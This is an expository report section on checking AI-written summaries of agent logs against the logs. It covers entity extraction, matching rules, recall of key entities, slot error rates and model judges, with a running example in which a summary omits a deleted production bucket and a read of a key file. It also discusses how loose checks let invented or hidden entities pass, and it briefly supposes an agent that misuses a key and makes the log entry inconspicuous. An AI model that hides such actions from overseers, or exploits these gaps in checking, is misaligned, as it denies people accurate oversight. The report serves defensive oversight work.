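Names of people, companies and places have no fixed format, so a program needs a *named-entity recognizer* to find them. This is a trained model that marks names in prose and sorts them by type. A recognizer with fixed settings gives the same output for the same text, so the check remains deterministic. The recognizer used in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2023) has an F1 score of about 91% on a standard collection of labelled text. If a recognizer misses a name in the summary, the program never looks it up, and nobody learns that the check skipped it. The miss rate would probably be higher on agent logs, since recognizers built for news have categories for people and organisations but none for storage buckets.

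To find invented buckets in the summary, the program has to recognise bucket names by their shape, such as "stg" or "prd" followed by two more parts with hyphens between them. A list of the buckets in the log isn't enough, because an invented bucket won't be on it. The program will miss any invented name that doesn't follow the company's convention.

Most checks will need both methods. For summaries of legal texts, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, used patterns to extract references to laws, which have a strict format, and a recognizer trained on court judgments to extract people, organisations and places. A check on agent logs could likewise use patterns for paths, addresses, buckets and amounts, and a recognizer for people and companies.

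Structured logs make it much easier to find the entities in the source. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) collects the security logs of a fictional company in 57 tables, and the alerts table has a column listing the entities involved in each alert. A program can read entities and their types from such a column without interpreting prose. It still has to extract entities from the summary, unless the overseer requires the summarizer to fill in a form.

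### Normalizing and matching names

People and programs write the same entity in different ways. Security analysts often "defang" a dangerous web address, writing it as "example[.]com" so that nobody opens it by accident. DomainTools' *Tools To Quickly Extract Indicators of Compromise* lists a tool that finds defanged addresses and can restore them. If an agent moves to the folder /home/deploy and then opens prod.key, its log may never contain the full path in one piece. A plain search would then flag a summary that correctly gives the full path, but a program that tracks the current folder would not.

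A program can also normalize too much. Ignoring capitalization is sensible for people's names, but on Linux, Prod.key and prod.key are different files.

After normalization, the program counts the matches. The formula for source precision comes from Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*:

source precision = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here N(h) is the number of named entities in the summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those with a match in the source. In one example from the paper, a model summarized an article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands and added a comparison with the UK, which the article never mentioned. Two of the three places named in the summary have a match, so its source precision is 67%.

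The result depends heavily on the definition of a match. Nan and colleagues accept an entity if the source contains any run of one or more of its words (an *n-gram*). If the article says only "Obama", then "Barack Obama" in the summary counts as a match. The rule ignores capitals, and a single shared word doesn't count if it is a common one such as "the". They leave out dates and numbers, which can be written in too many ways. They checked the recognizer and the rule by hand on ten news summaries and found no mistakes. This is encouraging, but the test was very small.

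On the backup summary, exact matching gives a source precision of 80%, as before, and flags stg-backups-us. If the program splits names at hyphens, the n-gram rule counts stg-backups-us as a match, because the log contains "stg" and "backups" as parts of other bucket names. Source precision then rises to 100%, and the program flags nothing. An invented file called /home/deploy/test.key would also pass, because the log contains "home", "deploy" and "key".

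The n-gram rule works for "Obama" because one distinctive word is usually enough to identify a person. But companies build system names from a few shared parts, and names that differ in only one part refer to different systems. Legal references have the same structure. In an example from Bendahman and colleagues, a generated summary refers to "Regulation (EC) No 809/1273" where the source has No 809/2004. The rule would accept the wrong number because both references contain the word "Regulation".

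A source precision figure means little unless the matching rule is reported with it. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), a recognizer found 985 names, dates and numbers in 500 news summaries, and 414 (42%) did not appear word for word in the source article. Under a looser rule, which counts an entity as unsupported only if none of its main words appear in the article, 66 of 550 people, organisations and places (12%) were unsupported. Part of the difference arises because the second count leaves out dates and numbers, which are the hardest to match word for word.

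The length of the source matters too, mainly for short numbers. In a log as long as those in *SLS-BENCH*, if each line starts with a time of day, every number from 0 to 59 will appear somewhere, so a plain search will find "37" even if the summary invented its 37 deletions. Matching only whole numbers, so that "14" doesn't match "2014", helps a little, but searching only the fields that record deletions helps much more. Long names such as prd-backups-eu rarely appear by chance, so they don't have this problem.

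### Matching numbers

Summaries often round or add up numbers, so exact matching would flag many correct numbers. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose four ways of matching a number as part of the Composite Hallucination Index, a score that covers entities, relations and quantities.

| Mode | What counts as a match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value in any format | "2.5K" for 2,500 |
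| Within 5% | A value close to one in the source | "About 190 objects" for 187 |
| Derived | The result of arithmetic on values in the source | 201 objects for 187 + 14 |
| Calendar-aware | The same date or time in other words | "Last Tuesday" for a date |

A number passes if any of the four modes applies. The total of 201 deleted objects passes as a derived value. For small counts, the 5% tolerance requires an exact match. Five per cent of 14 is 0.7, so the only whole number that matches 14 is 14.

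Tolerance makes sense for numbers that measure something, since deleting 190 objects is nearly the same as deleting 187, but not for numbers that identify something. Port 443 normally carries encrypted web traffic and port 445 carries Windows file sharing, yet the two numbers differ by less than half a per cent. A tolerance of 5% in each direction around an eight-digit account number such as 40718825 covers about four million other possible accounts, so a summary could name the wrong recipient of a payment and still pass the check.

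The program therefore has to identify the kind of number before it chooses a mode. Katwe and colleagues pair each number with the nearest noun phrase or entity, but only to choose between several numerical matches, so the pairing wouldn't stop a wrong port from passing.

Tolerance also becomes less useful as the source gets longer. About 140 well-spaced numbers can put every value from one to a million within 5% of one of them, and a long log contains many more than that. The derived mode has a similar weakness. A thousand different numbers have almost 500,000 pairwise sums and as many differences, so a program that tries every pair will find a derivation for many invented totals. The problem would hardly show up in the articles Katwe and colleagues used to compare subject areas, which averaged only about 3 to 11 quantities each.

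One solution is to make the summarizer record where each number comes from. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system that summarizes epidemic projections. Before each bullet point, the model has to write down which table rows it used, the values in them and any calculation, and confirm that these notes contain every number in the bullet point. The software removes the notes from the finished summary and saves them as an audit log. A second model then checks the numbers, allowing for rounding, changes of sign (a "16.6% reduction" for −16.6%) and simple sums such as 208,683 − 130,196 = 78,487.

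*EpiNarrate* uses a model for this last step, but written calculations would help a fixed rule even more. If the summarizer writes "187 + 14 = 201", a program only has to find 187 and 14 in the log and add them, rather than search for pairs of numbers that happen to give 201. The check doesn't prove that the two numbers belong together, but an overseer can judge that at a glance.

To interpret a relative date such as "last Tuesday", a program needs a reference date. Katwe and colleagues use the article's publication date. A log usually has a date on every line, but the program also needs the time zone, because 23:30 on Monday in London is already Tuesday in Brussels. Given the date of the consultation, a calendar-aware check could probably have flagged many of the invented dates that AI scribes wrote for "yesterday".

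For agent logs, it makes sense to match each type of entity by its own rule. The rules below follow from the problems described so far, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

| Entity in the summary | Differences to ignore | What should count as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket, host or file path | Quotation marks, shortened paths | The whole name, with the same capitals in file paths |
| IP or web address | Defanging | The whole address |
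| File hash or commit ID | Capitals | The whole string, or a long opening part of it, with the same type |
| Port, account or ticket number | Spaces | Every digit |
| Count or amount | Commas, currency format | The same value, a rounded value that the summary calls approximate, or a total with its calculation |
| Date or time | Time zone, date format | The same moment, as precisely as the summary states it |
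| Person or organisation | Titles, capitals | A distinctive word, such as a surname |

### The Composite Hallucination Index as a score

Katwe and colleagues combine their three scores, for entities (E), relations (R) and quantities (Q), into a harmonic mean:

CHI = 3 / (1/E + 1/R + 1/Q)

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and higher means more faithful. A harmonic mean gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. In one of their examples, a summary gives revenue growth as 18% instead of the source's 12% but is otherwise correct. It scores 0.92 for entities, 0.89 for relations and 0.36 for quantities. The harmonic mean is about 0.60, while the ordinary average would be 0.72.

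The researchers tested the index on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with summaries from 16 older systems. Human experts had rated every summary for consistency with the article, coherence, fluency and relevance. When the researchers averaged the scores for each system, the index ranked the systems in much the same order as the human ratings did. Its rank correlation of 0.66 was the highest of all the measures they compared.

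However, the 0.66 is a correlation with the average of all four human ratings, and only one of those, consistency, is about faithfulness. The correlation with consistency alone was 0.25, which could easily be chance with only 16 systems. The quantity score by itself had a correlation of 0.07 with consistency.

An overseer also needs to know whether a particular summary is reliable, which a ranking of systems doesn't show. Across the 1,600 summaries, the index had a correlation of only 0.084 with the consistency ratings. ROUGE-L, an old measure of word overlap with a reference summary, reached 0.139, and MiniCheck, a small model judge, reached 0.38. Because 82% of the summaries had the top consistency rating, there was little variation for any of the measures to predict. Katwe and colleagues recommend MiniCheck for deciding whether a given summary is faithful, and their index for comparing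 systems and diagnosing types of error.

Overseers could not use the index as it stands, because it requires a reference summary, normally written by a person. Somebody would have to read the whole log to write one, and the AI summary was supposed to make that unnecessary. The score rises when a summary names what the reference names and falls when it overlaps with the source, which the formula counts as "over-focus".

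Leaving the reference empty doesn't work either, because the two factors that raise the entity score are then always zero. A summary that names every entity in the source and nothing else scores about 0.30, the same as one whose entities are all invented. The four matching modes are still useful without the index, since a program can apply them to the summary and the log alone.

### False alarms

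The most informative study of flagged entities is small. Akani and colleagues examined 290 entities from 50 machine-written news summaries, 145 that appeared word for word in the article and 145 that did not. Three annotators classified each entity. The published percentages imply the following counts for the 145 entities without an exact match.

| What the annotators found | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
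| In the article in another form | 86 | 59% |
| Absent, but a reader could infer it | 17 | 12% |
| Absent, and a reader could not infer it | 42 | 29% |

The 59 entities in the last two rows were absent from the article, and 71% of them were hallucinated. But an exact-match program can't distinguish these 59 from the 86 variants, so it would flag all 145, of which only 42 (29%) were hallucinated. The variants included misspellings and dates in a different format, so good normalization would remove many of these false alarms. Summaries of logs may have fewer variants to begin with, since file paths rarely need rephrasing.

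Finding an entity in the source doesn't show that the summary uses it correctly. About one in ten of the entities that were in the article appeared in the wrong context in the summary, and looking up names one at a time can't detect this error.

#### Aliases

Some variants share no words with the original. Katwe and colleagues give a medical example in which a good summary uses "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" and a bad one invents illnesses. Their entity score was slightly higher for the bad summary (0.298 to 0.272). When they used a medical thesaurus to match concepts instead of words, the good summary scored higher (0.470 to 0.345). The example is unusually favorable to the thesaurus, which raised the average score by only 0.007 across 50 medical articles.

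Companies can build similar lists for their own systems, linking host names to IP addresses and staff names to accounts. Structured logs often contain these links already. For example, a sample sign-in table from Wu and colleagues shows the name John Anderson in the same row as an email address that begins with "jad". Without that row, a program could not match the name Anderson in a summary to the account in the log.

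#### Correct inferences

A reader who sees "New York" in an article can infer that the events took place in the USA, so Akani and colleagues count "USA" as acceptable in a summary. In the backup log, "production" would be an acceptable inference from "prd", and "Europe" from "eu". A company can write rules for common inferences, but it can't anticipate every inference.

In the study, inferable entities were used correctly about as often as entities that appeared in the article (88% against 90%). This suggests that flagging inferable entities brings little benefit, although 17 entities are too few for a precise comparison.

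#### Outside knowledge

Summarizers also add facts that they learned elsewhere. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung labelled 2,838 entities in 800 one-sentence summaries that a model called BART wrote of BBC articles. A reader could not infer 862 of the entities from the article, but 441 of these (51%) were true when the researchers looked them up. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

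This is consistent with the finding that 71% of absent entities were hallucinated. Akani and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if a reader couldn't infer it from the article, so even a true addition like Juncker's title could count. Cao and colleagues asked which hallucinations were true. Both studies used older models, and current ones probably invent fewer entities.

Looking up words in the article detected hallucinated entities with 93% accuracy, but distinguished true entities from false ones with only 81% accuracy. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier that also used the probabilities that a language model would produce the entity with and without seeing the article. The classifier was hardly better at detecting hallucinations, but it distinguished true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy.

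A detail that the summary adds is a problem for an overseer even if it's true. Suppose a summary says that the deleted production bucket held payroll data, but the log doesn't mention payroll. The statement may be correct and important, but the overseer will assume it comes from the log and can't tell whether it has another source or is a guess. The program should flag it as "not found in the log", not as "false".

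Summaries by human experts can contain even more outside knowledge. Bendahman and colleagues studied official summaries of European Union laws and found that roughly two-thirds of the entities in them did not appear in the law being summarized. The experts had added related laws for context. For example, the summary of a March 2019 regulation mentions a 2020 regulation that amended it, which the original text could not have mentioned. A check against the source would flag most of the entities in these summaries, although experts had included them on purpose.

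False alarms also arise when the check and the summarizer work from different material. XSum, the news collection that Cao and colleagues used, treats the first sentence of a BBC article as the human-written summary and the rest as the source. Nan and colleagues found no match in the source for 21% of the entities in these summaries, even with their generous rule, and had to discard about a third of the summaries. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, which have separate summaries, only about 3% of summary entities had no match. The BBC figure was higher because the opening sentences gave details that the rest of the article didn't repeat, not because the journalists had invented names. The same kind of false alarm will occur in oversight if the summarizer reads both the operator's request and the log but the program searches only the log.

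#### False alarms per summary

The false-alarm rate for whole summaries can be far higher than the rate for single entities, because a summary may contain many entities. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2% of sound entities and these errors are independent. A sound summary with 20 entities then has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, and a sound summary with 50 has nearly a two-in-three chance.

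Ranking the flags might help overseers decide which to look at first. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* found that unsupported names were only slightly rarer in ordinary text than supported ones. Choosing the rarer name from a pair with one of each kind identified the unsupported one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rarity would probably help even less with agent logs, where almost every bucket and file has a rare name.

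A simpler aid is to print the closest match next to each flag, such as "stg-backups-us not found, closest name stg-backups-eu". An overseer can then dismiss a misspelling or an alias in seconds and notice when a wrong bucket name deserves a closer look.

### Real strings with the wrong type

A summary can copy an entity exactly from the source and still mislabel it. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do the work of security analysts at a large technology company. One task was to read articles about attacks and list the technical traces that would help others detect them. In one case, a model reported a string beginning with "96ad4e" as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file, but the string was a commit ID, the label that the version-control system Git gives to a saved change in code.

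A lookup can't detect this error, because the string is in the article. Testing its format doesn't help either, because Git normally computes commit IDs with SHA-1, which gives them the same 40-character format as a SHA-1 file hash. Chen and colleagues warn that such a mistake can misdirect analysts' investigations. Anyone who searched the company's computers for a file with that hash would find nothing, and might conclude that the company was safe.

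They don't report how often models make this particular mistake. Between 69% and 88% of the traces listed by the four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) were correct, so errors of some kind were common, though these models are far behind current ones. The company's own system checks such details against outside databases like VirusTotal, which collects information about suspicious files and addresses. With this system, the share of correct traces rose by about two to five percentage points. But an outside database may have no record of a new malicious file, and it won't contain a company's private bucket names.

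With a structured log, the program can do a better check by storing each entity with the field it came from and looking up a file hash only among the file hashes. The commit ID would fail this check because the log records it in a different field. In a plain-text log, the program can look for words such as "commit" next to the string, which is less reliable. Lookup by field also works for numbers. If a summary of the backup log said that the agent had run for 14 minutes, a plain search would accept the 14, but a lookup by field would flag it because the log gives 14 as a number of objects.

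## Checking that what the source names has survived in the summary

A program can also do the reverse lookup, searching the summary for names from the log. It can't do this for every name, because a good summary omits almost everything. In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) marked which entities in 213 English texts also appeared in an expert's one-sentence summary, and only about 7% did. A check that reported every missing entity would have flagged the other 93%. Those texts averaged under a thousand words, and the share worth keeping from a 56,000-line log is far smaller.

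The program therefore needs a list of the entities that the summary must keep. Choosing these entities is harder than searching for them, and nothing reveals a gap in the list. If the key file isn't listed, for example, the program won't flag a summary that omits it.

### Key-entity recall

If K is the list of key entities and h is the set of entities in the summary, the formula mirrors the one for source precision:

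key-entity recall = N(K ∩ h) / N(K)

The backup summary keeps four of the six key entities, so it again scores 0.67. The program can also list the two missing entities, prd-backups-eu and /home/deploy/prod.key. These names are far more useful to an overseer than the score, because either one is reason enough to open the log.

The plain formula treats the production bucket and the routine email as equally important. A weighted version gives each entity a weight for severity:

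weighted recall = total weight of the key entities in the summary / total weight of all key entities

Suppose a critical entity weighs 10, a supporting one 3 and a peripheral one 1, using the three grades from the clinical rubric. The production bucket and the key file are critical, the test bucket and the count of 14 are supporting, and the count of 187 and the email address are peripheral. The summary drops both critical entities, so it keeps 8 points out of 28 and its recall falls to 0.29. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it would be 0.50. Because the score depends on the chosen weights, it means little to a reader who doesn't know them. An average can also hide a single loss. A summary that keeps 20 critical entities and drops one has a recall of 95%, and the one it dropped may be the theft. For critical entities, failing any summary that omits one is safer than relying on an average.

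The matching rules for names apply here too, but their errors have the opposite effect. A loose rule now hides omissions. If a shared word is enough for a match, "backups" in the summary counts as a match for prd-backups-eu, and recall rises to 0.83. A strict rule counts entities as missing when the summary mentions them in other words. *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) reports that 98% of the matches found by a string-matching program were correct, but that the program found only 39% of the entities the summaries mentioned. Many of those entities were ordinary phrases, which are easy to reword, so the program would do better on file paths. It would still miss a rewording such as "the production bucket". The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to copy names exactly.

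### Slot error rate

Recall ignores misattributions, such as the 14 deletions tied to the wrong bucket. An older method from data-to-text generation, the automatic writing of prose from structured data, handles this better. It treats the data as *slots*, each with a value, such as "area: riverside" for a restaurant. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, give the formula:

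slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots

The five lines of the backup log can serve as slots. The summary gets two right, the 187 deletions and the email. It leaves out the key file and gives wrong values for the restore test and for the bucket that lost 14 objects. With three errors in five slots, the error rate is 60%. A program that counted the wrong bucket as one missing slot and one added slot would find four errors, or 80%. Either rate reflects how bad the summary is, unlike a precision of 80% and a recall of 67%.

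Dušek and colleagues counted the errors with regular expressions. Their script had to match, for example, "cheap" to a price under £20 and "one-star" to a low rating. It made only 2 errors on 400 descriptions written by the generation systems, but it got at least one slot wrong in 39 of 200 written by people. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) found the same weakness in a keyword-based program, whose F1 score was 1.00 on system output and 0.65 on human writing. Those early systems repeated a few stock phrases. Today's language models vary their wording much more, so the results on human writing are probably a better guide to how such scripts would perform on AI summaries.

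Writing the patterns is also slow. The slot-matching program in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) took dozens of hours to develop for three datasets. More recent metrics such as *XQDT* (2026) use a model to label items as missing, incorrect or extra. A company can avoid most of the work by having the summarizer fill in a form, since a program can compare two fields without interpreting phrases.

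The method still depends on a list of what the text should mention. A restaurant in this data has at most eight attributes, and the description is supposed to mention all of them. A log has thousands of possible slots, so somebody has to decide which ones the summary should include.

### Choosing what goes on the list

There are at least four ways to build the list, and they would produce different ones for the backup log.

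| Method | Likely entries | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Types fixed by policy | Both buckets and the key file | The failed test, unless the policy covers test results |
| First-seen values | The production bucket and the key file, if this agent has never used them | Harm that the agent has done before |
| Predicted salience | The test bucket and the 187 deletions | The single line about the key file |
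| Facts extracted by a model | Possibly all five lines | Whatever the model overlooks, which can change from run to run |

#### Types fixed by policy

A policy might require the list to include every location the agent wrote to or deleted from, every credential it read and every recipient outside the company. With a structured log, a program can collect these from the agent's tool calls without using a model. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of how coding agents shorten their own histories, calls a summary "a prediction about the session's future needs". A fixed rule applies the same criteria to every session without predicting what will be needed. This suits oversight because text in the log that makes an action look unimportant doesn't change what the rule selects.

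Some evidence suggests that fixed rules can work as well as letting a model choose what to keep. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening an agent's history on 100 real software issues, using a mid-sized Qwen model. Deleting old tool outputs by rule left the success rate almost unchanged, while having a model summarize the history lowered it by 11 percentage points for a similar reduction in tokens. On command-line tasks, though, nearly every method tested lowered the success rate. Deleting old tool outputs would also be a bad rule for overseers, who need them as evidence.

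An entity's type is also only a crude guide to its importance. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) includes a compaction prompt with a section for "Exact identifiers", which requires the model to copy IDs, web addresses, file paths, ports, hashes and dates exactly. This gives a routine commit ID the same protection as the path of a password file. A policy also covers only entities that appear in the program's input. If an agent runs a script called cleanup.sh, the tool call includes the script's name but not the names of the buckets it empties.

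#### First-seen values

A program could instead list every new value, such as a bucket that the agent has never touched in earlier runs. This needs no policy about types, and it could flag a kind of target that nobody thought of. Nobody seems to have tested it for summaries. Agents constantly create temporary files, so the program would have to look for new folders, hosts or accounts rather than new files. A more serious problem is that it would miss repeated access. An agent that has read the production key every night for a month would no longer trigger the rule, and neither would one that read the key during the period used to establish what was normal.

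#### Predicted salience

Researchers call an entity *salient* if it is central to what a text is about. *GUMsley* counts an entity as salient if it appears in the expert's summary, and models often left these entities out. On 24 test texts, GPT-4's summaries mentioned 56% of the salient entities, and those of BRIO, a specialised summarization model, mentioned only 26%. Telling GPT-4 to include up to three salient entities from each text raised its share to 65%. The standard is slightly unfair, because two good summaries of the same text can mention different entities.

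*GUM-SAGE* reduces this problem by using five summaries of each text and scoring each entity by how many mention it. GPT-4o, when asked directly for the salient entities, found only 32% to 38% of those with the top score. A system that combined several methods found 76%, but only about a quarter of its picks were right. GPT-4o also picked too many entities mentioned early in the text. Current models would surely do better on both tests.

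Even with better predictions, salience would still be the wrong criterion for oversight. A fair one-sentence summary of the backup log would mention only the deletions, because the line about the key file is unrelated to them. But that line matters because of what somebody could do with the key, and a careful agent that wanted to misuse the key would make the line as inconspicuous as possible.

What models keep in a summary can differ from what experts consider important, even in ordinary documents. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, research papers and meetings in 10 to 200 words, and tracked which questions the summaries could still answer as they got shorter. Each model was very consistent in what it kept, but the models' choices had an average correlation of only 0.24 with experts' ratings of the same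 questions. For example, three physicians all gave the question about statistical results the top rating of 5, while its place in the summaries corresponded to a rating of 2.5. The experts also disagreed with each other, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.16 for astrophysics papers.

Asking a model what matters can work better than inferring it from the model's summaries. GPT-4o's explicit ratings correlated at 0.53 with the experts' ratings, about twice the correlation for its summaries. This is a reason to make the list of key entities separately from the summary, even when the same model makes both.

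Another option is to learn what matters from summaries that experts have already written. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes the doctor's own summary would cover. For a new patient, the system ranks the sentences, has a language model compare the top 100 with the AI-written summary, and reports those it doesn't cover. In a blind test on 25 admissions, two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from this system and ten from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained system and 3.3 from the GPT-5-mini version.

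A company could try the same with past investigations, using the log lines that investigators cited as examples of what matters. It would have far fewer examples than a hospital, and the list would favour harms that somebody had already caught.

#### Facts extracted by a model

A model can also read the log and list the important facts before anyone writes the summary, so the summary can't influence the list. Of the four methods, only this one is likely to include the failed restore test without a specific rule. But the list needs pruning. When Fox and colleagues used unaudited lists of about 62 facts per consultation, their check flagged 98.7% of sound notes. One way to prune the list is to ask whether adding each fact to the summary would change an overseer's decision. Similarly, MED-OMIT, an earlier method described by Lin and colleagues, weights a missing fact by its effect on a simulated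 diagnosis.

A program can check part of such a list using fixed rules. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns policy documents into if-then rules. A model first marks the passages that contain instructions, then converts them into rules, each with a quotation from the document. Finally, ordinary code makes two checks that would also suit a list of facts from a log.

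The first check looks for each quotation in the document. If there is no exact match, the program slides a window along the text and scores the similarity at each position as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the quotation and the window. It discards the rule unless the best score exceeds 0.85. The second check, for coverage, requires that every passage the model marked have at least one surviving rule whose quotation overlaps it by half or more. The program sends uncovered passages back to the model for another attempt, then logs and leaves out any that remain uncovered. On Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which runs to about 15,000 words and produced 119 rules, both measures exceeded 0.94.

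A threshold of 0.85 is too lenient for names. The window is 50 characters longer than the quotation, so a 300-character quotation that has "stg" where the document has "prd" would score about 0.91 and pass. Quotations shorter than about 140 characters can't reach 0.85 against a window that long, so they pass only if they match exactly, which happens to protect short log lines. A check on logs should require names to match exactly, whatever the length of the quotation.

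A bigger limitation is that the coverage figure includes only passages that the model found. If the model overlooks an instruction, coverage can still be 100%. In a structured log, a program can catch some of these omissions by checking that every recorded deletion appears on the list. Leaving out the passages that remain uncovered may be acceptable for a set of editing rules, but in oversight a person should see those entries.

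### Keeping limits apart from the summary

Limits on what the agent may do belong on the list too, and summaries often lose them. Asking the summarizer to preserve them helps, but not enough. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to the compaction prompt, the better of two models went from keeping 3.3% of the limits in long chats to keeping 37.6%.

They had much more success with a separate extractor. After every user message, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. When it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a registry, along with a short quotation as evidence. The summarizer never rewrites the registry, because the software appends it to each new summary.

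| Setting | Limits kept by the summary | Limits kept by the registry | Compliance with summary only | Compliance with registry added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

A model complied if it chose the permitted answer from two options, so compliance without the registry was hardly better than guessing. With the registry, compliance came within about two percentage points of its rate when the researchers restated the limit after the summary.

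The test used 15 limits that the researchers wrote, and real users are often less clear. Retention also doesn't measure how many passing remarks end up in the registry. Of the five types of limit, the extractor did worst on limits on actions, such as not sending messages, though it still kept 88% of them. Overseers probably need these limits most.

The extractor would probably record nothing for the backup log, because its instructions are to ignore requests that concern only the current task, such as "delete old backups from stg-backups-eu". An overseer should therefore receive the operator's request word for word, as well as the registry. A program could then compare the buckets named in the request with those in the deletion commands and report prd-backups-eu as a mismatch.

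### When the list is longer than the summary

A policy that covers every write target could easily produce 300 entries for one long run. A 200-word summary couldn't hold them all even if it contained only names, and readable prose holds far fewer. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rewrite its summaries of 100 news articles so that each version packed more entities into about the same length. Human-written summaries contained 0.15 entities per token, and GPT-4's densest contained 0.167. If a token is roughly a word, a 200-word summary at these densities has room for about 30 entities. Recall on a list of 300 could then reach only about 10%, so the check would fail every summary, however good.

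Summaries don't get much longer when the records do. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, but the average summary grew only from 672 to 857 tokens, leaving about an eighth as much room for each original event.

A longer summary would help but can't remove the problem. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, points out that when a summary is shorter than the record, two different records can produce the same summary. The backup run could have had the same summary even if the agent had never opened the key file, and an overseer with only that summary could not tell the two runs apart.

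Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) make this limit precise in *Context Compaction Theory*. They treat a summary as a single message from someone who has read the record to someone who must answer questions about it, where the sender doesn't know which question will come. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that meets the same error limit. Mathematicians have already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

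They also gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that it would only be asked whether a given item was in the set. The answers after compaction were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed to check set membership, made far fewer errors at the same size, so prose is an inefficient way to store a long list even when the writer knows what the list is for.

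An overseer doesn't have to store the list in prose, because the full log still exists. The program can attach the complete list as a separate file, require the summary to name only the critical entries, and group the rest by location with a count for each, as in this invented example of a run that wrote to 300 files.

| Where the agent wrote | Files |
|---|---|
| /tmp/build | 260 |
| The project's source folder | 36 |
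| /etc (system settings) | 3 |
| /home/deploy/.ssh/authorized_keys | 1 |

The last file controls who can log in to the deploy account, and adding a line to it could give an outsider lasting access. A summary that said "300 files written in four locations" would be accurate but would hide that file. The table should therefore group only routine entries and give each critical one its own row. A program can produce the table directly from a structured log and check that every file falls into exactly one row and that the rows add up to 300.

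## How model judges decide whether a summary is supported

The false claim "Restore test passed" contains no wrong name or number, so catching it reliably requires a model judge, which compares meanings rather than strings.

Judges differ in how much text they compare at once and in what they return. Most evidence about them comes from news articles, conversations and answers to questions, which are far shorter than agent logs.

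### Entailment classifiers

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The agent deleted 14 objects" entails "the agent deleted some objects", but not the other way round. An entailment classifier takes two texts and predicts whether the first supports the second, returning a label or a probability.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built an early model judge for summaries, called FactCC. It takes an article and one sentence of the summary, and returns "consistent" or "inconsistent". No large collection of labelled summaries existed, so the researchers made training examples from sentences in news articles. They kept some sentences intact or paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. They made others false by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or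 by adding or removing a "not". On 503 sentences from real summarization systems, FactCC reached 74% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%. The same base model trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data scored about 52%.

A company could make training examples from its own logs at almost no cost by swapping one bucket for another or "passed" for "failed". But a classifier trained on them would be best at catching errors that resemble the swaps, and summarizers also make errors that nobody has written a rule for.

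Two later systems, SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023), split the source into pieces. SummaC scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score and averages these over the summary. AlignScore does much the same with passages of a few hundred words. Splitting the source lets a small model handle a long document, but Kryściński and colleagues had already warned that one summary sentence may draw on several parts of the source. For example, no single line of the backup log supports a total of 201 deletions. The averaging is a bigger problem for an overseer, because one false sentence among twenty lowers a 0-to-1 score by at most 0.05.

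### Questions and single claims

Other early judges checked a summary by asking questions about it. In QAGS (2020), one model writes questions about the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The system then compares the answers. For the backup log, "Which bucket lost 14 objects?" gets the answer stg-backups-us from the summary and prd-backups-eu from the log. The method can detect a count attributed to the wrong bucket, an error that can't be found by looking up single names.

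Checking a summary by question answering can fail when the question contains the error. The log has no answer to "When did the agent delete objects from stg-backups-us?", but a model may supply one anyway. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They add that one question often covers several facts, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them is false.

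A third design splits the summary into short claims and checks each against the source. In an example from the same paper, police investigated the company Philips for a month and let it keep trading, but the summary says they investigated Amazon and ordered it to close. The claims would include "The investigation lasted a month", which is true, and "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations", which is false. A verdict of "false" still doesn't show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong.

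Checking whether a summary is supported can be inexpensive. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) credits MiniCheck (2024) with showing that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at this task.

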